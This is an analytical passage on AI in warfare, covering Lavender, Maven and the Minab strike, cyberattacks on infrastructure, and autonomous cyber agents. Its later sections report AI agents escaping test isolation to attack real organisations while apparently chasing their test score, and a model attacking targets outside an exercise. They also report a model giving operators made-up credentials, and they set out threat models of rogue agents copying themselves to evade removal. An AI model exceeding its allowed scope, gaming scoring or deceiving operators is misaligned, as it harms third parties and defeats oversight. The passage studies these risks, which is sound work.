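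If the sources are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At one hour each, the same officer would need around 18 years. An army could assign more officers, but hour-long checks would still take 180 times as much labour.

The check would also have caught very few errors. An officer who confirms only that the target is male will notice if the software has marked a woman, but not if it has marked the wrong man. Even a list that was 90% accurate would wrongly include 3,700 people, most of whom might pass the check.

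Other software may have made each mistake deadlier. The Conversation summarises +972's reports on two related systems. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, while "Where's Daddy?" tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. With such tracking, a wrong name on the list puts a whole household at risk.

None of this would make Lavender an autonomous weapon, because it applied no force and a person had to authorise each bombing, which is level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. But as the light-bulb example showed, approval adds control only if the person knows enough to refuse. By that standard, the procedure Abraham's source described kept a human in the loop but did not give that person meaningful control.

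Commanders, not software, made some of the decisions that +972 criticised. They set the "permissive policy for casualties" that Abraham reported, and they decided how little checking would be enough. A perfectly accurate list would have spared people marked by mistake, but it would not have protected the relatives and neighbours of those correctly marked.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The American military has been more open about its use of AI in the war with Iran, where the US air and missile campaign began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them. The 18th Airborne Corps used the same decision-support system to do targeting work with about 20 people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and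 What Does It Do?* traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The software company Palantir took over the work after Google withdrew in 2018.

Maven gathers satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners clicking, dragging and dropping to put together a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Defense One (2026) explained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is one part of the system. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

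US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Claude suggested a similar number of targets, but they may not have been the same ones, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets struck long before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

### The strike on the school in Minab

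On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Straits Times article with reporting by Bloomberg. Other counts are as high as about 175.

Outsiders established much of what happened. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between the two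 between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by late October 2026. The public knows about them only through officials who spoke to journalists. Early on, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed a New York Times report that the inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting information.

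Bloomberg added in September that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The officials also described why nobody caught the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their view that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to settle the targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. They said some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying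 flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school, and the Pentagon has published no document that attributes any role in the strike to AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and the public still has no official answer.

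Semafor's sources had said in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Their account and that of Bloomberg's sources could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If planners assumed that Maven would warn them about stale records, and nobody had built it to do so, the planners made a mistake about what the AI would do, which would be an example of automation bias.

We cannot tell whether planners without Maven would have noticed the school. They would have consulted the same database, and Semafor observes that anyone relying on old records would probably have accepted that the site was military. They might have found the changes by comparing old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison, but slower planning would have left more time to do so.

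Speed can also do harm without making any single decision worse. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is badly out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets on the first day has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one target with an outdated record. A force that strikes 1,000 has a 63% chance, even if it checks each target just as carefully. To keep the risk at 10%, the faster force would need records about ten times as reliable.

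People had given the Tomahawk its target location, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. It also hit what its operators had aimed at, so they had not lost control in the strict sense. They were wrong about what the target was, as the crew of the Vincennes had been about the airliner they shot down. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a tracking test that fits this strike almost word for word. They asked whether a system would indicate that there were children at the target if there were. The American targeting process as a whole failed that test, even though one analyst had apparently recorded part of the answer.

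Palantir has since built tools to search the intelligence again for facts that would rule out a target, a source told Bloomberg. These could help, because software can compare thousands of satellite images without getting tired, but they would need access to every relevant database, including the one with the analyst's note. They could also make the original problem worse if planners took the absence of a warning as proof that a site was safe to bomb.

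### Why autonomy is hard to prove afterwards

In Minab, video and missile fragments were enough to identify the weapon, and therefore the country that fired it, but not to explain how the school came to be on a target list. Proving that a weapon chose its own target is harder still, because whether the weapon or a person chooses may depend on a software setting. A Kargu-2's wreckage could look the same whether a pilot or a computer picked the target.

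Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. A recording of a live video link that lasted until impact would suggest that a pilot was at least able to watch. The absence of a link would prove much less, because the drone might have been searching by itself, following a target that a pilot had marked before the jamming began, or flying to fixed coordinates. Footage from the drone's own camera might show a box around a vehicle without showing whether a person or software had drawn it. The explosion may also destroy the drone's memory.

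The people who know whether a weapon acted on its own often have reasons to misrepresent it. A manufacturer may want buyers to think its drone is highly autonomous and critics to think it is not. An army might exaggerate a weapon's abilities to frighten its enemy, or play them down to avoid legal questions. The lack of a confirmed case in Libya is therefore only weak evidence that no autonomous killing took place there. The same uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident claims that a particular drone acted on its own.

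A good log could settle most of these questions. For a drone, it would record the target profile, the permitted search area, the last human command and how the software classified what it detected. For a decision-support system, it would record the software's recommendation, what evidence the officer opened and how long the officer looked before approving. Such a log would have shown whether officers really spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza, and whether anyone opened a recent picture of the site in Minab.

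But the military would own the log and could decide when others saw it. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. More than 120 days later, the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October, sources told Bloomberg that top Pentagon officials intended to hold back the report on the strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could still delay by not declaring the report complete. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly finished for several months, while The Straits Times quotes the department as saying it was still under way.

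## Cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and how they spread

A cyberattack can harm people from a distance because computers run the equipment that supplies electricity, water and fuel. Some malicious software also copies itself between machines, so it can reach people its makers never considered.

### How an attack on computers reaches people

Power stations, waterworks and pipelines use industrial controllers, small computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and switches. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes three layers in an attack on such a plant. Malware spreads through ordinary office and engineering computers, then changes what the controllers do, and the controllers damage the equipment. Causing that damage requires a physical weakness, such as a rotor that breaks at certain speeds, so the attacker has to understand the plant as well as its computers.

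The plant's operators may notice nothing, because their screens show readings from the controllers. If malicious code supplies false readings, the screens look normal. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, the operators then lack reliable information about what they are controlling.

Hospitals are easier to disrupt because they depend on ordinary computer networks. Staff who cannot open records or test results may have to cancel appointments and send ambulances elsewhere, even if the attack has not affected any medical equipment.

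The harm from an attack depends on how long the disruption lasts and what people can use instead. Most households can manage two hours without electricity in June, but a week without heating in a snowstorm could kill people.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. An early version interfered with valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed their rotor speeds. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually, and estimates that they delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years. But outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the damage is uncertain.

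Stuxnet's spread is better documented. By 29 September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, leaving some 40,000 elsewhere. The count included only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so the true total was probably higher.

Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Langner explains that contractors carried infected laptops to their other clients, and that remote connections between company networks then spread the code across continents.

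Stuxnet's makers put some limits on its spread. For example, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. But this did not limit the total number of infections. If every infected computer passed the code to one new stick, and every stick infected three more computers, the tenth round alone would infect 59,049 computers.

Experts disagree about whether the attackers intended this spread. Grooten (2014), summarising research by the security firm Kaspersky, attributed it to errors and design flaws. Langner argues that the attackers expected and accepted it, because the code reported infected machines back to them.

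The attackers could not call Stuxnet off. According to Langner, the code had no function for removing itself from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked traffic to the servers the attackers had used to monitor and modify the campaign, and from then on Stuxnet ran by itself.

Stuxnet reached 40,000 computers outside Iran, but its destructive code acted only on controllers set up like those at Natanz. This was in effect a very narrow target profile, and it contained the physical damage far better than the limits on copying contained the spread.

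### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely cut off electricity at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The companies restored it within a few hours, eWeek reported.

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, workers had to go to the substations and operate them by hand to restore electricity, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. The power companies still worked under constraints afterwards. A company that no longer employed people who could run its substations manually would presumably have taken longer to recover.

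Attackers struck Ukraine's grid again in December 2016, cutting power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), by the American electricity-industry body E-ISAC and the security institute SANS, analyses the malware reportedly involved.

Both attacks were short and stayed in Ukraine. The self-spreading malware of 2017 did not stay where it started.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

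WannaCry was ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was badly affected, though it was not the specific target. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that WannaCry affected 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England, and infected 603 other NHS organisations, mostly family doctors' practices.

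Health officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was over 19,000. Five emergency departments could not treat some patients. The National Audit Office found that nobody knew how many ambulances had gone elsewhere. These figures measure the care the NHS postponed, not how many patients suffered as a result.

A cybersecurity researcher stopped the outbreak that evening by activating a kill switch in the code. The NHS had no kill switch of its own, and its recovery would have been harder if an outsider had not found this one within hours.

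NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in software that Ukrainian businesses had to use for tax reporting, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), and spread to large foreign firms through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It resembled ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

The shipping company Maersk had problems loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the drug company Merck stopped production and had to borrow vaccines from an American emergency stockpile.

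The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion, but an early count of losses companies had reported came to $1.2 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as placing 80% of the damage in Ukraine. ESET sells antivirus software, so it was probably counting infected computers rather than financial losses.

Firms that NotPetya never infected also lost profits. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compares customers of the infected companies with similar firms that had no such supplier. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the similar firms. With their losses included, the total drop in profits was four times the drop at the infected companies alone. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Banks escaped infection and could lend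 to firms in trouble, so an attack that also disabled banks might have done much more damage.

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too, according to Fortune (2018). If the accusation is right, those infections suggest that the malware spread further than its makers intended.

### Poland in December 2025

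The best-documented recent attacks on energy supplies took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The team compared the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy.

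The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator could no longer communicate with the sites. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but according to analyses, the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had gone offline. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the malware before it could erase the plant's data.

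In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack in December 2025, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators reacted quickly, and the heating stayed on.

CERT Polska linked the December 29 attacks to a group that analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

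The attackers had partly automated the destruction, but they chose which networks to enter and placed the malware there themselves. This is probably why the damage did not spread around the world as NotPetya's did. Nobody in Poland lost heating, which suggests that attackers who keep more control over their code do not necessarily achieve more with it.

### Losing control without AI

The Morris worm of 1988 is the clearest case of losing control of self-spreading code, and one of the oldest. It was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it copied itself so widely and used so much network capacity that it caused massive disruption. Its author did not want this and could not stop it in time, so the case meets both parts of the definition of loss of control.

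The later cases are less clear examples of lost control. Stuxnet's makers could not stop it, but they may have accepted its spread. NotPetya's makers wanted to cripple Ukrainian organisations and probably did not want to infect Russian computers, although they may have cared little about damage to Danish ports. If they foresaw that damage, it resulted from recklessness as much as from loss of control.

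These programs spread beyond their makers' control without AI. Each followed fairly simple rules for copying itself, and its makers could not foresee all the networks in which those rules would operate. This is closer to Wiener's version of the control problem than to Bostrom's, because the programs did not need to understand that anyone might want to stop them.

### Whether cyber war will take place

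The political scientist Thomas Rid doubted that cyberattacks amount to war. In a 2012 article and a 2013 book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, he used a definition from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. An act of war must be violent or at least potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. Rid argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions and that states were instead using computers for sabotage, espionage and subversion.

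Stuxnet supports Rid's argument that cyberattacks are sabotage and not war. It broke machines for a political purpose, but it killed nobody and worked in secret, which is an unlikely way to force a government to give in. The power cuts that cyberattacks caused in Ukraine lasted hours, while bombed power stations can take months to repair. Rid's argument is less reassuring for civilians, because a patient whose treatment is cancelled after a cyberattack on a hospital is no better off if the attack counts as sabotage.

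Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers an explanation of why cyber operations so often disappoint the states that use them. They depend on secretly exploiting flaws in someone else's system, and this forces attackers to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
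- Control covers both the system under attack and the effects produced through it.

Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of speed, control and the number of systems affected, and that maximising two severely weakens the third. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, and so makes more mistakes and has less control. Affecting more systems makes it more likely that a victim will discover the operation and shut it down. Avoiding discovery and harm to bystanders takes more preparation, which slows the attack and often means attacking fewer systems.

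The cases mostly fit this pattern. Stuxnet's physical effects were precise, but the operation took years. NotPetya affected a great many computers, and its makers lost much of their control over where it spread. In Poland, suspicious activity began at the large heating plant in March, nine months before the attack, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible. The attackers failed to turn off the heat, even though they may have had months to prepare.

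Critics think Maschmeyer overstates how fixed the limits are. Jason Healey (2022), who studies cyber conflict, objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations are less useful the more urgent and important the goal is. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American cyber operations take weeks or months largely because US Cyber Command inherited an intelligence agency's patient habits, not because the technology requires it. If so, reorganisation could make them faster with less loss of control than the theory suggests.

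The trade-off also holds only if everything else stays the same. If AI agents made it quicker to study a target, for example, they could increase speed without reducing intensity or control.

Even if Maschmeyer is right, the trilemma limits attackers' gains more than it limits the harm to civilians. An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders loses little by giving up control, because the resulting harm falls on the bystanders. NotPetya may have been of little strategic use to Russia and still have cost other people billions of dollars.

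### When a cyber operation is an "attack" in law

Many of the law of war's protections for civilians apply to "attacks", which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers generally agree that a cyber operation is an attack if it can be expected to injure someone or physically destroy something. They disagree about operations that switch a system off without breaking it.

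Israel has taken the narrow view that a cyber operation counts as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would also count a loss of function if repairing it meant replacing physical parts. The ICRC includes any operation designed to disable a computer or network, and France includes any that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily.

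Suppose that during a war, hackers open the switches at a substation and black out a residential district for six hours, until engineers close them again. Nobody is hurt. France, and probably the ICRC, would consider this an attack, so the rule against attacking civilian objects would forbid it. Israel would not consider it an attack, so on its view that rule would not apply. If the hackers also ruined the control equipment so that engineers had to replace it, most of the Tallinn experts would call it an attack too.

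The narrow view fits the word "violence" better, but it leaves a large gap in protection in a society where losing a service can be worse than losing a building. The dispute matters less for hospitals, because the law separately requires warring parties to respect and protect medical services.

Many sites serve both the army and civilians, such as a power station that supplies a barracks, a city and a hospital. The station becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions. Lawyers disagree about which indirect harms to count, such as illness after the water pumps stop.

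A cyberattack that turns off a power station for a day may be more humane than bombing it because it does less harm, but only if the attack stays inside the station. A commander who releases self-spreading code cannot weigh the harm to civilians without some idea of which computers it will reach. The law of war also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Code that targets as narrowly as Stuxnet did might pass that test, while code that erases data on every computer it reaches probably would not.

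These rules apply only in armed conflict, so they did not cover WannaCry's effects on British hospitals. The UN norm of 2015 was meant for peacetime. A group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a state should not breach its obligations under international law by carrying out or knowingly supporting cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. The UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by the group's recommendations.

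The norm avoids the dispute about physical damage because it also covers loss of service. But it is voluntary, and it condemns only conduct that already breaches international law. The word "intentionally" also lets a state argue that it complied if its code disabled a foreign port by accident. The experts' report came out in July 2015, and a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine five months later.

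## What autonomous AI agents add to cyberwar

NotPetya followed fixed rules for copying itself and could not pick its victims or change its approach when something failed. An *autonomous cyber agent*, AI software that plans and carries out a cyber operation without a person directing each step, could do both. That might make it more selective than NotPetya, but also harder to predict and stop.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a rogue tank could cause a catastrophe, but they think a rogue cyber agent built for a military could. They reason as follows:

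1. AI tools can already help at every stage of a cyber operation, so building an agent that runs a whole operation is mainly a matter of fitting the tools together.
2. States have reasons to aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, and to field them before testing them fully.
3. Software needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance, so a rogue agent would not stop for lack of supplies.
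4. An agent that copies itself across many networks can survive the removal of most of its copies.

They define a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, and they put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence. The evidence for its first step has become much stronger since they wrote in 2025, but the fourth step is still mostly conjecture.

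### What AI agents can already do

Dubber and Lazar divide a cyber operation into seven stages, from studying the target to the final act, such as destroying data. They found AI tools that could do most of the work at every stage except the last, in which an agent has to decide for itself what to do. In their example, a government gives an agent a single instruction, to disrupt another country's election. The agent works out which systems to disable and when officials will be least able to recover. In 2025 they considered a reliable agent of this kind technically possible, but nobody had shown that one existed.

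Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and that AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion campaign, and only a few intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes gave its operators made-up login details.

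The 80–90% figure measures the agent's share of the work, but people still direct the operation if they choose the targets and decide what to steal. The group also relied on a commercial service whose provider could cut off its access. A state that wanted an agent to keep working under attack would need to run its own model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced AI models on simulated networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

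AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

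These tests were easier than real operations in that AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts someone who closes the way in, the chance stays near 30%. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that the simpler tests have become too easy for models and that evaluators now need to include active defenders.

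AISI also estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent could run a campaign for months.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserved this level for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of Astra's capabilities and does not mean anyone has used the model to attack infrastructure. OpenAI says the public version refuses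 advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber capabilities.

### Whether agents are too brittle

Some experts doubt that agents can handle real operations. TechInformed reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

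Dubber and Lazar reply that a machine can interpret a network more easily than a battlefield, because computers exchange data in standard formats that label what the data is. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt.

The two worms show that unreliable code can do great harm, so an agent that fails at its mission may still wreck computers along the way. But Langner's analysis of Stuxnet suggests that precise physical damage takes detailed knowledge of the plant. An agent can't learn from labels on network traffic what will happen to a boiler when a valve closes.

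Agents are also becoming less error-prone. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, false AI-written reports flooded programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. By 2026, curl was receiving more reports of genuine flaws than it had before AI. Together with AISI's results, this makes brittleness a weak objection for poorly defended networks, though it is still a serious one for well-defended networks.

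### Whether a state has used one against infrastructure

There is no public evidence that any state has used a fully autonomous agent against infrastructure. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no deployment at all. The closest cases fall short of such an attack. The Chinese campaign was espionage, and people directed it. In Poland, the attackers automated part of the destruction but chose the networks themselves. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian state-backed hackers using malware that queried a language model as it ran, a much more limited use than planning an operation.

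Mittelsteadt and colleagues also mention a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers used OpenAI and Anthropic models together. The attack reached infrastructure organisations, but AI can help people break into a network without running the operation by itself.

A state might keep a successful operation secret, and investigators might not be able to tell an AI agent's work from that of a skilled human team. States may therefore have used such agents in cyberwar even though no case is known.

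### Why a state might want one

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim cyber agents at infrastructure because threatening essential services can put pressure on a government. The short power cuts in Ukraine give reason to doubt that such threats work, but the argument requires only that leaders believe they do, or want the option in a crisis.

People can attack a power grid without an autonomous agent, but autonomy becomes attractive if a state has too few skilled hackers, wants to strike many targets at once, or expects to lose contact with its software. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) suggests that autonomous cyber capabilities will strengthen smaller states as well as dominant ones, but leaves open whether this will lead to minor skirmishes or to serious conflict between major powers.

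Governments may also delegate cyber operations to others. An American memorandum concerns a programme in which private companies would conduct cyber operations for the government, and according to a Just Security article, nothing in it excludes operations run by AI. Dubber and Lazar warn against giving powerful agents to proxies, which may lack the discipline to prevent misuse or accidental spread. A contractor under an enforceable contract is easier to supervise than a criminal gang, but both put more people between the government and the agent.

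### Automatic retaliation

A state might also build an agent to strike back if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts its networks off from the world. Dubber and Lazar call this a "cyber dead hand", a name based on Cold War ideas for automating nuclear retaliation. They think it would appeal most to states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

Such a system would be especially hard to control because it is designed to act when nobody can give it orders, which is also when a recall command would be least likely to reach it. If damaged cables or a software fault cut the country off, the agent might mistake the outage for an attack and retaliate while engineers were still looking for the cause.

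Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If the system has a one in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking an accident for an attack, the chance of at least one unprovoked retaliation over ten years is about 31%. Requiring a second source of evidence would lower the risk, as the ground radars did for Petrov in 1983, but an attack that cut off the country might cut off the second source too.

The agent would also have to identify whom to punish. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response. An automatic system would have to do this without human deliberation, and a third country could exploit its mistakes to start a conflict between two others.

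The threat might not deter anyone. A rival has to know about a deterrent to fear it, but a state that proves it has hidden access to a rival's power grid helps the rival find and close that access. A vague threat avoids this problem but is easier to dismiss.

### Removing every copy

Dubber and Lazar think self-copying could turn a rogue agent into a catastrophe. They admit that a single model in one data centre is as fragile as a single weapon. But if copies had spread to many networks, defenders would have to find them all, and any copy they missed might make more.

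Suppose defenders find each copy with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they find all *N* copies is 0.99 to the power of *N*. This is about 37% for 100 copies. For 1,000 copies, it is about one in 23,000, and ten copies survive on average.

The result looks much less bleak if the defenders search again. A second search that also finds 99% of the remaining copies, independently of the first, raises the chance of removing all 1,000 to about 90%. The survivors may multiply between searches, though. If each becomes *r* copies and the next search finds a proportion *p* of them, the expected number of copies changes in each round by a factor of:

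r × (1 − p)

If defenders find and remove 99% of an agent's copies in each search, the expected number of copies falls as long as each survivor becomes fewer than 100 before the next search. If they find only half, the number grows once each survivor becomes more than two. Defenders could therefore defeat an agent without finding every copy at once, but only if they searched thoroughly and often.

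The calculation also assumes that finding one copy does not help defenders find another. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that ordinary worms behave the same way on every machine, so one software fix or shared warning sign can stop all of them. Agents that adapt to each network would not share this weakness. Some copies might also sit in networks that nobody monitors, so a second search would probably miss the same ones as the first.

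A surviving copy must also be able to run. Capable models need far more memory and computing power than most computers have. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could spread parts of its model over many machines, but this makes it more fragile. If a model needs ten machines and defenders have a 50% chance of finding each one, all ten survive about once in 1,000 times. Spare copies of each part would make the agent more resilient but would take up more storage and network traffic. They acknowledge that slow and unreliable connections would limit such an agent, and expect a well-funded state to overcome this within a few years.

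Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders could miss so much traffic, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without prompt detection, as in the AT&T leak of 2024. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that a hostile agent may blend in with a company's own AI agents. These are good reasons to think that an agent could arrive unnoticed. It would be harder to run a large model unnoticed for months on other people's machines, because someone would be paying for the electricity and computing time.

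There is little direct evidence for self-copying by AI agents. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication in older models, one supporting it and one against it, and rated the evidence "speculative".

The possible responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue AI. The first two could disable many of the services they were meant to protect. Containing an agent before it had copied itself widely would be much better.

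### Agents that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

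The agents attacked a real company while pursuing something connected with their score, much as Wiener imagined a war machine pursuing a win on points. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This was a loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions and the operators did not stop them in time.

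The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A model that attacks a real network because its testers set up the exercise badly may be doing what they asked. In that case, the mistake is in the boundary people set, as when a loitering munition's search area includes a village.

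AISI has seen agents exceed their instructions in simulation too. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for the Astra tests, so the 29.2% figure does not describe the public version. It still matters for military use because a state building an offensive agent would have to remove or weaken safeguards that block attacks.

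These incidents are the best evidence so far that people can lose control of cyber agents, but they support only part of Dubber and Lazar's argument. The companies had told their models to practise attacks and were presumably running the models themselves, which made them easier to shut down. Neither company described a population of copies that survived attempts to remove it. A military agent running on other people's computers would be harder to shut down, and the people it attacked might not know whom to contact.

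### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argued that cyber attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Agents could plausibly improve speed and intensity together. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that preparing a sophisticated attack on a well-defended target now takes months, and that people can manage only a limited number of intrusions at once. Agents could shorten the preparation and attack thousands of targets at the same time, adapting to each.

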